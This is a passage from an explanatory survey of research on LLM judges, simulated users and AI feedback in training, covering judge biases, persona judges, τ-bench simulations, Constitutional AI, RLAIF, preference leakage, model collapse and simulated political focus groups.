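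Researchers can correct for a judge's order bias in two simple ways. They can have the judge compare each pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as a tie, which doubles the number of judgments and leaves some pairs undecided. They can also randomize the order, so that the bias cancels out in a model's average win rate but remains as noise in each label. Adding three example judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65 to 77.5 percent, though Zheng and colleagues warn that consistent verdicts are not necessarily accurate.

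A longer reply may contain more useful information, so testing whether AI judges favor length itself requires adding length without adding content. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a list, had GPT-4 reword the list, and inserted the reworded version before the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude each preferred the padded answer 91 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-4.

People also like longer replies. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, each additional 100 characters in a full conversation raised the odds that people ranked a model first by about 15 percent, and simulated raters showed a similar preference. A judge that ignored length would therefore predict these people less well. The researchers included length in their regressions, which shows how much of a model's lead remains when conversations are equally long. How much a judge should correct for length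 depends on the raters. The preferred replies tended to be wordier in one dataset used by Cao and colleagues and less wordy in another.

An AI judge may prefer its own replies because they are better, so researchers compare its preferences with people's preferences for the same replies. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 gave itself a 10 percent higher win rate than people did, and Claude gave itself a 25 percent higher rate. But both also favored some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favor itself, so the researchers drew no firm conclusion. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), later studies found that judges recognize and prefer their own text, and linked this to how familiar the text is to the judge. A judge from another company could share the preference if the same style is familiar to it.

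A panel of judges from different companies should cancel out preferences that only one of them has. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which a panel of small judges tracked human ratings better than one large judge. But a panel cannot correct preferences that all its judges share. When judging research ideas, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with each other 82 percent of the time, much more often than either agreed with people.

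A correction based on a small sample of human labels, as in prediction-powered inference, also works for biases that all the judges share. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies such a correction to win rates. In a test on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models, uncorrected judges sometimes ranked the models wrongly, and the correction improved the ranking. The method corrects the average win rate but doesn't show which individual verdicts are wrong.

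### Judges that imitate particular raters

A judge can use a persona to predict what one rater would prefer, rather than what most people prefer. PRISM is suited to testing this because it records personal details about each rater. One profile quoted in *Drift* (2025) describes a divorced Christian woman aged 45 to 54 who works full-time and uses language models every day. Raters also described their values and how they wanted an AI system to behave.

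Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, gave GPT-4 a person's profile and two replies that the person had rated. GPT-4 picked the person's preferred reply 73 percent of the time, whether it had the full profile or only the profile's least important item. It was apparently predicting which reply almost anyone would prefer. The profiles were more useful for Pew survey questions, where accuracy was 63 percent with the full profile and 59 percent with only the least important item.

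PRISM therefore offers little evidence that personas explain why raters disagree. It also can't directly show how much they disagree, because most participants wrote their own requests and so rated different replies. *Drift* adds that each person contributed at most 50 ratings, and that people's stated preferences may differ from the ones they apply.

*PRISM-X* based its twins on more information. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and real conversations with the four models, and had it rank the models as that person would. Across all participants, the strength of the simulated preferences for the four models correlated at 0.99 with the strength of the human preferences, but a correlation based on four models is weak evidence, and the simulation swapped the top two. For individuals, GPT-4o identified the favorite model in 40 percent of trials, compared with 25 percent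 for random guessing. People's own ratings and rankings pointed to the same favorite 69 percent of the time. GPT-4o also ranked the first model in the prompt as best in 34 percent of trials and the last model as best in 15 percent, a much stronger position bias than people showed.

A rater's past judgments may be more informative than a profile. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,200 judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness from 32 trained annotators, who could also answer "neutral". The judge's prompt contained up to eight of an annotator's earlier judgments. Some versions added the annotator's spoken explanations or a log of what they had looked at on screen. The best combination was 9.9 points more accurate than the same kind of judge without information about the annotator. Explanations helped most, while the logs often made predictions worse.

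The hardest annotators to simulate were those who often disagreed with the consensus or, especially for helpfulness, often answered "neutral". Those who disagree with the consensus are also the ones an ordinary judge represents worst, so a personalized judge would be most useful for them, but it helps them least.

Asking a judge to rate its confidence helps identify reliable predictions. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4 rate its certainty from 1 to 100. On the 120 PRISM pairs where its rating was at least 80, it was right 91 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent on the other 871. Offering a tie as a third option did not help, because the models rarely chose it. GPT-3.5's confidence ratings were much less informative, and on the Pew questions its confident answers were no more accurate than the others.

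But a judge can be confident without knowing the person well. Given only the least important item from the profile, GPT-4 was still certain about 92 pairs and right on 88 percent of them. In these pairs, one reply was probably clearly better. A developer who keeps only the confident predictions would discard seven out of eight comparisons, most likely the ones on which people differ.

The profiles may not contain enough information to predict a person's answers. When Dong and colleagues gave crowd workers 300 of the Pew questions with the same profiles, the majority of three workers predicted the person's answer 63 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for GPT-4. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) accordingly treats persona-based ratings as imperfect substitutes for human ratings and combines the two to estimate a population's average rating.

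## Simulated users of AI assistants

An AI judge can compare two finished replies, but testing an assistant that rebooks flights requires a conversation with it. Hiring people for every test is slow and expensive, so a language model often plays the customer. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), from the AI company Sierra, is a well-known test of this kind. Newer benchmarks such as *T1-Bench* (2026) still use a language model in place of a human user.

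### A request to change a flight

τ-bench has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The assistant gets the company's policy and a set of tools for reading and changing its database. The simulated customer, played by GPT-4 in the original version, gets an instruction that the assistant can't see. An invented one might look like this:

> You are Ana Ruiz. You have a basic economy ticket from New York to Seattle on May 20 and want to fly on May 21 instead. If the airline won't change the ticket, you want to cancel it and book the cheapest direct economy flight on May 21. You have one bag to check and will pay with the credit card on file. You want to know the total price.

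Ana asks to move her flight. The assistant looks up her reservation and reads in the policy that the airline doesn't change basic economy tickets. It has to refuse the change, offer to cancel and rebook, find the right flight, ask about bags and payment, and get her consent before it uses the tools. When Ana has what she wants, she sends a stop signal.

A program then compares the final database with the correct one. The old reservation must be gone, and the new one must have the right flight, one bag and the right card. The program also searches the assistant's messages for the price. The assistant scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. The wording of the conversation doesn't otherwise affect the score. Yao and colleagues revised each instruction until only one final database could be correct, which is why Ana's specifies the card.

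Now suppose the assistant asks how many bags she has, and the simulated Ana wrongly says two. The assistant books two bags, as it should, and fails the task. It also fails if she ends the conversation before the booking. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that simulated customers make mistakes, such as approving a product without checking its features, but argue that real customers do too and that assistants must cope with them. That argument is reasonable for careless mistakes, but a real customer who says she has two bags probably does have two.

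Such errors are common. In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench, annotators read 100 airline conversations in which GPT-4.1 played the customer. The simulated customer made an error in 47 of them, and in 13 the error made success impossible.

These errors weigh more heavily in τ-bench's measure of reliability, pass^k, which is the chance that an assistant succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If it succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate is:

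> pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successful ones. With six successes in eight attempts, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54 percent. In the original tests, GPT-4o succeeded in 61 percent of single attempts at the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25 percent. If the simulated customer independently made success impossible in 13 percent of conversations, a perfect assistant would score 0.87⁸, or 33 percent, on pass^8. Still, when Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed shop conversations, they attributed 36 to the assistant and four to faulty instructions.

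τ²-bench adds a phone company whose customers have tools of their own. The assistant can't switch off airplane mode on the customer's phone, so it has to explain how. GPT-4.1 succeeded in only 34 percent of these tasks. It did 18 points better when it could operate the phone itself, so guiding a customer was a large part of the difficulty.

The simulated phone also made the simulated customer more reliable, with errors in 8 of 50 conversations, three of them critical. When the assistant asks what the status bar shows, the answer comes from the phone's software, so the model doesn't have to invent it. But the annotators mainly counted departures from the instructions, and a simulated customer can follow every instruction and still behave unlike a real one.

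### Why assistants make unusual users

Developers train assistants to give complete, well-organized and agreeable replies, but people asking for help often type a few words, leave out details and lose patience. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models trained as assistants could play the user. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, offered an answer 61 percent of the time, although a person who had asked the question would presumably not know it. It also almost never ended a conversation at the point where the real user had.

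Naous and colleagues then trained a model, UserLM-8b, to write the user's side of a conversation. They had GPT-4o summarize what the user wanted, without giving the details, in each of about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. The model learned to produce each of the user's messages from this summary and the conversation so far, and to produce a special marker where the user had ended the conversation. They started from a base model because starting from an assistant-trained one gave worse predictions of what users wrote.

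UserLM-8b gave away the answer in only 6 percent of the multiple-choice conversations and was much better at ending conversations. It also predicted real users' messages in the PRISM dataset more accurately than the assistant-trained model of the same size and family, with a perplexity (e raised to the average loss per token) of 7.4 versus 36.3.

The assistant's score depended heavily on which model simulated the user. On 65 math and programming tasks, GPT-4o as the assistant scored 74.6 percent when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4 percent when UserLM-8b did. Part of the drop may have come from UserLM-8b making the tasks harder, because it often added requirements, such as forbidding certain built-in functions. The experiment included no human users, so it can't show which score is closer to what the assistant would get with real users.

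### The same tasks with real people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. They also ran the tasks with 31 models as the customer. The assistant, which always used GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6 percent of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding in up to 77.8 percent of conversations.

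The simulated customers wrote differently from people, as the figures for GPT-4o show:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite word such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switch to another request or approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. When asked for a name and ZIP code, the human participant typed only those, while GPT-4o wrote full sentences and volunteered that it didn't remember the order number. The person needed eight turns, compared with three for GPT-4o.

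UserLM-8b did worse than most general-purpose models on an index of similarity to people, scoring 62.0 out of 100. The best model scored 76.0, and people compared with other people scored 92.7. UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. It had learned from brief summaries of what users wanted, which may not have prepared it for τ-bench's detailed instructions. The assistant succeeded less often with UserLM-8b than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to UserLM-8b's trouble following instructions. A lower success rate, such as the 57.4 percent in the experiment by Naous and colleagues, therefore doesn't show that a simulated user is more realistic.

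Telling the model to behave more like a person didn't solve the problem. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the 11 percent for people, but expressions of uncertainty rose to twice the human rate. The assistant's success rates with the simulated users also moved further from its success rates with people.

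Participants often disagreed with the database check about whether a task had succeeded. They considered the task successful in 71 percent of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 percent of those that passed. Either can be wrong, since a participant may overlook a wrong booking and the check can reject a solution that would have satisfied a customer. Later audits also found errors in some of τ-bench's tasks.

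The participants were role-playing customers, and an AI judge removed conversations in which they seemed to do it badly. Some of those conversations may have realistically shown careless customers. If so, the difference in success would be larger in real use than in the study.

### Differences between groups of users

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The American groups were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Most groups had about 40 people. Each person did four of 18 shop tasks with an assistant based on GPT-4o. To vary the difficulty, the researchers chose three tasks for each number of times the assistant had succeeded, from zero to five, in five attempts with a simulated customer. Its success rate with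 simulated customers was therefore 50 percent overall.

| Group | Success with people | Average gap per difficulty level |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| US, Standard English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
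| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The last column shows the average absolute difference, across levels, between the success rates with people and with simulated customers. For speakers of Standard English, the overall success rate was almost exactly the 50 percent found with simulated customers, but only because errors at different levels canceled out.

Some of these gaps come from how the researchers chose the tasks. The hardest tasks were ones where all five simulated attempts had failed, but Americans succeeded in 31 percent of their attempts at them. Five attempts at a task with a true success rate of 20 percent would all fail about a third of the time, so some new simulated attempts would probably have succeeded too.

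That can't explain the differences between groups, since all of them faced the same pool of tasks. The difference between the two American dialect groups remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. It reached 19 points among people aged 55 and over, though only 22 AAVE speakers were in that age group. Because the groups also differed in race, the study can't show that dialect itself was the cause. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

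Simulation also changed which problems a developer would see. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the assistant alone for 49 percent of the failures with simulated customers and 24 percent of those with people, where the customer was usually at fault. A developer who saw only the simulated failures might work on the assistant's use of its tools and neglect misunderstandings with customers.

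An assistant's score also depends on which model plays the customer. On all 115 shop tasks, the same assistant succeeded 67.0 percent of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 percent with Sonnet 4.5. Two assistants' scores are therefore comparable only if the same model played the customer. Neither study had people talk to more than one assistant, so it is unclear whether simulated customers at least rank assistants correctly. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing assistants broadly in simulation, then checking the ranking with people on a smaller set of tasks.

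### Training with a simulated user

A simulated user can also help train an assistant. Ordinary training on preferences scores one reply at a time, which favors answering immediately over asking what the user wants. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead score a reply by how the conversation goes afterward:

> Reward of a reply = average score of its simulated continuations
>
> Score = task success − min(λ × length, 1) + AI judge's rating

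The length is the number of tokens in the conversation, λ sets the penalty for length, and the judge rates qualities such as engagement from 0 to 1. Suppose a user wants help with an article about congestion charges. The assistant could write a draft at once or first ask who will read it. For each option, GPT-4o-mini plays the user for the next few turns. Suppose the continuations score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 after the draft, and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 after the question. The rewards are the averages, 0.5 and 0.7, so training makes the assistant more likely to ask the question.

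Wu and colleagues trained a small Llama model this way for writing, programming and math, and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. The trained model performed 18.5 percent better on average across the three kinds of task, but the absolute gains were modest. For example, it solved 16.5 percent of the math problems, up from 12.5 percent for the prompted model. An AI judge's ratings of how interactive the conversations were also were 46 percent higher. The conditions were favorable, because GPT-4o-mini played the user in both training and testing, and the training reward already included a similar rating.

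The test with people is therefore more informative. In Wu and colleagues' study, 201 crowd workers wrote a document with the original model, the prompted one or CollabLLM, without knowing which they were using. Satisfaction was 17.6 percent higher with CollabLLM than with the original model, and people spent 10.4 percent less time. Some complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given. Training with a simulated user helped real people with writing, but the researchers didn't test it with people on programming or math.

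An assistant can still learn habits that work only on the simulator. Suppose it succeeds 60 percent of the time if it starts work immediately, and 90 percent of the time if it first asks four questions and the user answers them all. Simulated users quit at 1 percent of the questions and real users at 15 percent. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | No questions | Four questions |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | 60% | 0.99⁴ × 90% = 86% |
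| Real users | 60% | 0.85⁴ × 90% = 47% |

Training would teach the assistant to ask all four questions, which would make it serve real users worse than before. A length penalty would help only if it happened to match real users' impatience. The opposite mistake can occur if simulated customers always supply their order number, because training then doesn't reward the assistant for learning how to find an order without one.

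The differences that Zhou's and Seshadri's teams measured make such failures plausible, but neither team trained an assistant to see whether they occur. Testing the trained assistant with a different model as the user would reveal habits that work with only one simulator, but not habits that exploit the patience that most simulators share. To detect these, developers can have a few people talk to the assistant periodically during training and check whether their ratings fall while the simulated scores keep rising, as happened with AlpacaFarm's reward model.

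## Training on simulated preferences

CollabLLM learned from a simulated user's side of the conversation. Developers can also train an assistant without a simulated user, by having an AI judge compare the assistant's replies and training on the judge's preferences. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and the version with human raters is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A judge's mistake distorts only one score in an evaluation, but in training it affects how the next model behaves.

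### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, replaced human judgments of which reply is less harmful. They started with an assistant that they had trained on human feedback to be helpful, but not to refuse harmful requests. The method has five steps:

1. The assistant answers a request that should provoke a harmful reply, such as one for help getting into a neighbor's wifi.
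2. A prompt tells the assistant to criticize its reply according to a written principle, drawn at random from a list of 16, and then to rewrite it. This happens four times, with a new draw each time.
3. The researchers fine-tune a base model on the rewritten replies and on ordinary helpful ones.
4. The fine-tuned model writes two replies to each harmful request. Another model, usually a base model, reads them along with a principle and gives the probability that each is the better one.
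5. The researchers train a reward model on these probabilities and on human comparisons of helpfulness, then train the assistant to score highly on it.

Under one principle, the judging model picks the reply that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The model therefore has a persona of sorts, but the persona is an ideal person rather than a member of a real population, so no survey could show whether the model's answers are accurate.

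Human judgment still entered at many points. The researchers wrote the example judgments in the prompts and the 16 principles, which they describe as written in an ad hoc way. People wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 harmful requests and made all 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness. When the researchers trained the assistant for too long, it became preachy and told users that they were valued, so the researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction.

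The researchers also adjusted the strength of the model's preferences. Training on probabilities worked much better than training on a single winner per pair. But when the judging model wrote out its reasoning first, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 100 percent, and the assistant learned to give extreme replies. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent, which kept the direction of the model's preferences but meant that the researchers set most of their strength.

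Crowd workers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human judgments of harm, at the same level of helpfulness. But the test instructions gave the assistant trained with AI feedback an advantage. Bai and colleagues told the crowd workers to prefer an explanation to an evasion if both were equally harmless. The older assistant had been trained on the judgments of raters who simply picked the more harmless reply, which rewarded evasive answers like "I can't answer that".

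### AI feedback against human feedback

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues made a more direct comparison at Google. They trained one small model on human preferences and another on the preferences of a larger model, PaLM 2 Large, to summarize Reddit posts, give helpful replies and give harmless ones. The larger model read two responses, usually reasoned about them, and estimated the probability that each was the better one. It did this with the responses in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results to reduce its position bias. They trained a reward model on the averages, then trained the small model to get high scores from it. People judged the finished models.

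| Human verdict | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to that of the starting model | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful reply preferred to that of the starting model | 64% | 63% |
| Reply is harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

People preferred the model trained on AI feedback to the one trained on human feedback 50 percent of the time for summaries and 52 percent for helpful replies. Neither figure differed significantly from an even split. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Training on both kinds of labels worked no better than training on human labels alone.

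Human preferences also guided the AI labels, because the researchers chose the prompt for each task whose labels best matched human raters' choices. With the best prompts, the labels matched those choices for 78 percent of summaries, counting only pairs on which the raters were confident, 69 percent of helpful replies and 72 percent of harmless ones. Similar average results could still hide losses for some people, as with the pooled and personalized models in *PRISM-X*.

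These results are now mostly of historical interest, because both the judges and the trained models were much weaker than current ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, describes how AI feedback has since spread from preference labels to evaluation and to rubric-based rewards for tasks whose answers a program can't check. It is hard to tell from outside how much of a current assistant's training relies on AI feedback, because most developers don't disclose their training data (Li, Sun and colleagues, *Preference Leakage*, 2025).

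Lee and colleagues warned that AI feedback could pass a judge's biases on to the trained model and amplify them. This could happen through several loops, in which a model's output returns as training data or as the standard for later models:

- A judge favors models that learned from its own output.
- Models become more alike, while judges fail to reward the alternatives that some people prefer.
- People hand in model-written answers as their own, and researchers treat them as human data.
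- People's own opinions move toward what models tell them.

Researchers have shown the judge's favoritism directly in experiments, but only over one round of training. For the other three loops, they have evidence on some of the parts and infer the rest.

### Judges that favor their own students

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 requests. They then fine-tuned copies of a small base model on each set of answers, which made three "students". Finally, the three large models judged the students' replies against one another. For each student in a pair, the researchers computed how much the judge that had taught it raised its win rate:

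> Leakage = (win rate from its own teacher − average of both teachers' win rates) / average of both teachers' win rates

Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 62 percent of the time when GPT-4o is the judge, but 38 percent when Gemini is. The average is 50 percent, and GPT-4o's judging puts its own student 12 points above that, so the leakage is 12 / 50, or 24 percent. The final score averages the leakage for both students.

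For GPT-4o and Gemini, the actual score was 23.6 percent with one base model and 27.9 percent with another. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero with both, so the bias is common but not universal. It also depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that produced the training data. These are the scores for students of GPT-4o and Gemini, or of models related to them:

| Relationship between the judge and the source of the training data | Leakage |
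|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The source had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series of models | 8.9% |
| Same company, older series | 2.8% |
| Same model, but students learned from its preferences between replies, not from its own replies | 5.2% |

The last row is closest to AI feedback and shows a much smaller bias than training on a model's own writing does. Leakage grew steadily with the share of model-written data in the training mix, with no threshold below which it disappeared.

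The judges could not identify their own students' replies better than chance. But a small classifier trained for the task identified the right student 82 percent of the time, so the replies did contain traces of the teacher. When another model rewrote the replies to remove their style, leakage between the GPT and Gemini judges fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. Removing the formatting had nearly the same effect.

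The leakage score uses no human ratings, so it doesn't measure which judge is closer to what people prefer. Li and colleagues therefore also tested GPT-4 on pairs that people had judged, in which one reply came from a model trained on the output of GPT-4 or its relatives. GPT-4 wrongly chose the related model 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly chose the other one. Adjusting its verdicts with a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points, but changing the prompt didn't help.

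A developer who repeatedly keeps the version its own judge rates highest could amplify this bias each time. The study covers one round of training, so it doesn't show how quickly the bias would grow or whether it would level off.

### Similar replies and a single standard of quality

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, and compared the replies using embeddings. In 79 percent of cases, one model's replies to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity between replies from different models was between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river, and less often to a weaver.

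Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these numbers exaggerate the problem. Two replies to the same question share a topic and a format, which makes them similar even if their ideas differ. Among pairs with clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, 20 to 32 percent still had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found 61 percent above that level among all pairs of replies to the same question, even with a setting meant to increase variety. So some excess similarity remains, but much less than the original comparison suggested.

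The critique confirms that the models often repeat the same metaphors. Rivers appeared in 90 percent of the original replies that Schaeffer and colleagues examined and in 81 percent of replies from 15 other models. Neither team collected human replies for comparison, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. Asking for a poet's unexpected imagery reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable replies from 48 to about 35 percent, but didn't significantly increase the number of different ideas.

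Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 replies and 25 human verdicts on each of 500 pairs. Reward models and AI judges tracked the average human ratings less well when two replies were about equally good or when the raters disagreed. Schaeffer and colleagues did not examine this result. This is partly expected, because when average ratings barely differ, more of the difference is noise, and any predictor correlates with them less. The result still matters for training, because a reward model that gives two equally popular replies different scores trains the assistant to favor one of them.

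In theory, this kind of selection can remove variety by itself. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, analyze models trained repeatedly on whichever of their own outputs a reward function scores highest. With one fixed reward function, the output tends to shrink to a narrow set of high-scoring replies. With several reward functions that represent different preferences, the model can settle on a stable mix of replies under certain conditions. A developer could apply this by training separate judges for groups that disagree, provided the judges represent those groups well.

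It is unknown whether such a loop explains why today's models are similar. Jiang and colleagues mention shared training data and contamination with other models' output as possible causes but did not test either.

### How much variety could disappear

A small calculation shows how variety could shrink over several rounds. Suppose people rate congestion charges from 0 to 10, and their ratings have a variance of V. A model trained on the ratings produces new ones with 80 percent of the variance. The next model trains on a mix of these and fresh human ratings, which make up a share m of the data. If v(t) is the variance of the training data after t rounds, then:

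> v(t+1) = mV + (1 − m) · 0.8 · v(t)

| Share of fresh human data | Variance after 1 round | After 5 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 33% | 0% |
| 10% | 82% | 48% | 36% |
| 20% | 84% | 60% | 56% |
| 50% | 90% | 84% | 83% |

The variance stops falling when the fresh data restore as much variance as the model removes. For m = 0.2, this happens at 0.2 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.8), or about 56 percent of V. The 80 percent figure is invented, and the formula assumes that human and simulated ratings have the same average. If the averages differ by d, mixing the ratings adds m(1 − m)d² to the variance, so the data could look varied when they consist of two separate clumps.

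In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found that variety can disappear even without such a steady reduction. Suppose one person in 1,000 holds some opinion, and a perfect model of the population generates 1,000 answers. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them expresses the opinion (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If none does, a model trained only on those answers can't recover it. Shumailov and colleagues prove that if each generation fits a normal distribution to a fixed number of samples from the previous one, the variance eventually goes to zero. They call the general process model collapse.

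Researchers fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a replacement for that text, fine-tuned the next model on the replacement, and so on. Later models predicted the original text less well. They produced more of the passages to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some strange ones that it would never have written. Keeping a random 10 percent of the original text reduced the decline to a minor one, although these models also trained for twice as long. The researchers generated text by searching for likely continuations, which itself favors common passages over rare ones.

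Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that new data normally join old data instead of replacing them. They trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous ones, errors grew with every round. When the new stories were added to all the earlier ones, errors stayed level or fell. (The "real" stories in this test came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.)

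They also explain the difference mathematically for a simple linear model. With replacement, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. With accumulation, round i adds error in proportion to 1/i², because each new round's data are a smaller share of the whole. The total error then stays bounded, since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. If the dataset grows at the same rate but is entirely synthetic, the error rises more slowly than with replacement but still without limit.

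This proof concerns random error, not the steady narrowing in the congestion charge example. If each round in that example adds a synthetic set as large as the original human one and all earlier data are kept, 74 percent of the variance remains after five rounds, compared with 33 percent under replacement. But only 43 percent remains after 100 rounds, because the original human ratings are by then about 1 percent of the data. Accumulation slows this kind of loss, but only new human data stop it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar loss in images of faces, where accumulation preserved major differences such as gender but lost details such as glasses.

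The language experiments showed no such decline, even when the researchers generated text at a low temperature. But the experiments ran for only a few rounds and measured prediction error, which may barely change when rare content disappears. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarizes later research as showing that the outcome depends on the quality of the first model, the share of real data and the size of the samples, as well as on repetition.

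These experiments show that variety can disappear in a closed loop, but they all trained models on generated text or images. AI feedback trains models on generated judgments, so the experiments don't measure how much variety an assistant loses when a model replaces its human raters.

### Model-written answers in human data

Adding fresh human data works only if people produced the data. A participant in an online study can ask a chatbot for an answer, and the researcher may not notice. When Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect the missing human baseline for open-ended questions, they suspected that models had written most of the answers in their small pilot, so they did not use it. A suspicion about one pilot with three prompts is little evidence of how common the problem is in ordinary surveys.

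If half of the supposedly human ratings in the congestion charge example came from a model, the real share of fresh human data would be 10 percent instead of 20, and the variance would settle at 36 percent of V instead of 56.

Contamination would also make simulations look more accurate than they are. Suppose a simulated respondent matches real people's answers 60 percent of the time and model-written answers 90 percent of the time. If models wrote 30 percent of the reference answers, its measured accuracy would be 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 90 = 69 percent. A researcher could mistake the 9 extra points for a better simulation. Similarly, a judge that matches contaminated preference labels may only be matching another model's output. The size of the effect in real training data is unknown.

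### Opinions that move toward the model

Models could also change what people think, and then even people's own answers would contain traces of model output. *Technohybridism* (2026) distinguishes this social loop from model collapse because the loop can operate without anyone retraining a model. It also passes through people and institutions, who choose what to repeat and can reject model output.

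Survey experiments have long shown that a short text can change the opinions people state, and there is no obvious reason why text from an assistant would be different. But the loop would matter only if everyday use moved many people's opinions in the same direction and the change lasted. The research that Jiang and colleagues cite on this concern is mostly about creative work. Doshi and Hauser, for example, report that generative AI makes individuals more creative but their collective output less diverse. People who write similar stories with an assistant's help may not come to hold similar opinions, so the effect on opinions is still an inference.

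Researchers could test whether an assistant makes people's opinions more uniform by giving it to a random half of a large group for several months, then having everyone answer a survey without its help. If it does, answers should vary less among the people who used it than among the rest, especially on topics they discussed with it.

Fresh human data would not fix this kind of loss, because V itself would shrink in the congestion charge example. If V fell to 80 percent of its original value, a mix with 20 percent human data would settle at 44 percent of the original variance instead of 56 percent. Simulated respondents would also become more accurate even if the models did not improve, because the people they are compared with would have become more like them.

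## Whether simulated people may replace real ones

Political parties hold focus groups to hear how voters talk about an issue. A moderator typically leads six to ten people through a discussion of up to two hours, and recruiting them can take weeks. A group of simulated voters can hold a similar discussion within hours. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether a party may rely on such a simulation depends mainly on what the party wants to learn.

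### Simulated focus groups for political parties

One purpose of a focus group is to find out how voters arrive at their opinions. A driver might start out against a congestion charge, hear another participant describe her child's asthma, and end up arguing about who should be exempt. The other is to choose between options, such as three slogans for the same policy.

Novelli and colleagues rule out replacing people for the first purpose, however little is at stake. For the second, they require more human evidence as mistakes become more costly:

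| What the party wants | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| To understand how voters form opinions | A group of real people, with AI only assisting |
| To compare messages for internal learning | Personas from a prompt, or simulations built from voter data |
| To compare messages for a limited, reversible decision | Simulations built from voter data, preferably with a quick human check |
| To choose messages for paid advertising or targeting | Simulations with a human check, then live groups or experiments before launch |

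They object to simulation for the first purpose mainly because it is inaccurate. They cite simulated debates in which models playing members of opposing political camps still followed the model's default norms, and simulated focus groups that soon began repeating the same opinions. Models also tend to be too agreeable, which can create a consensus that real voters would not reach.

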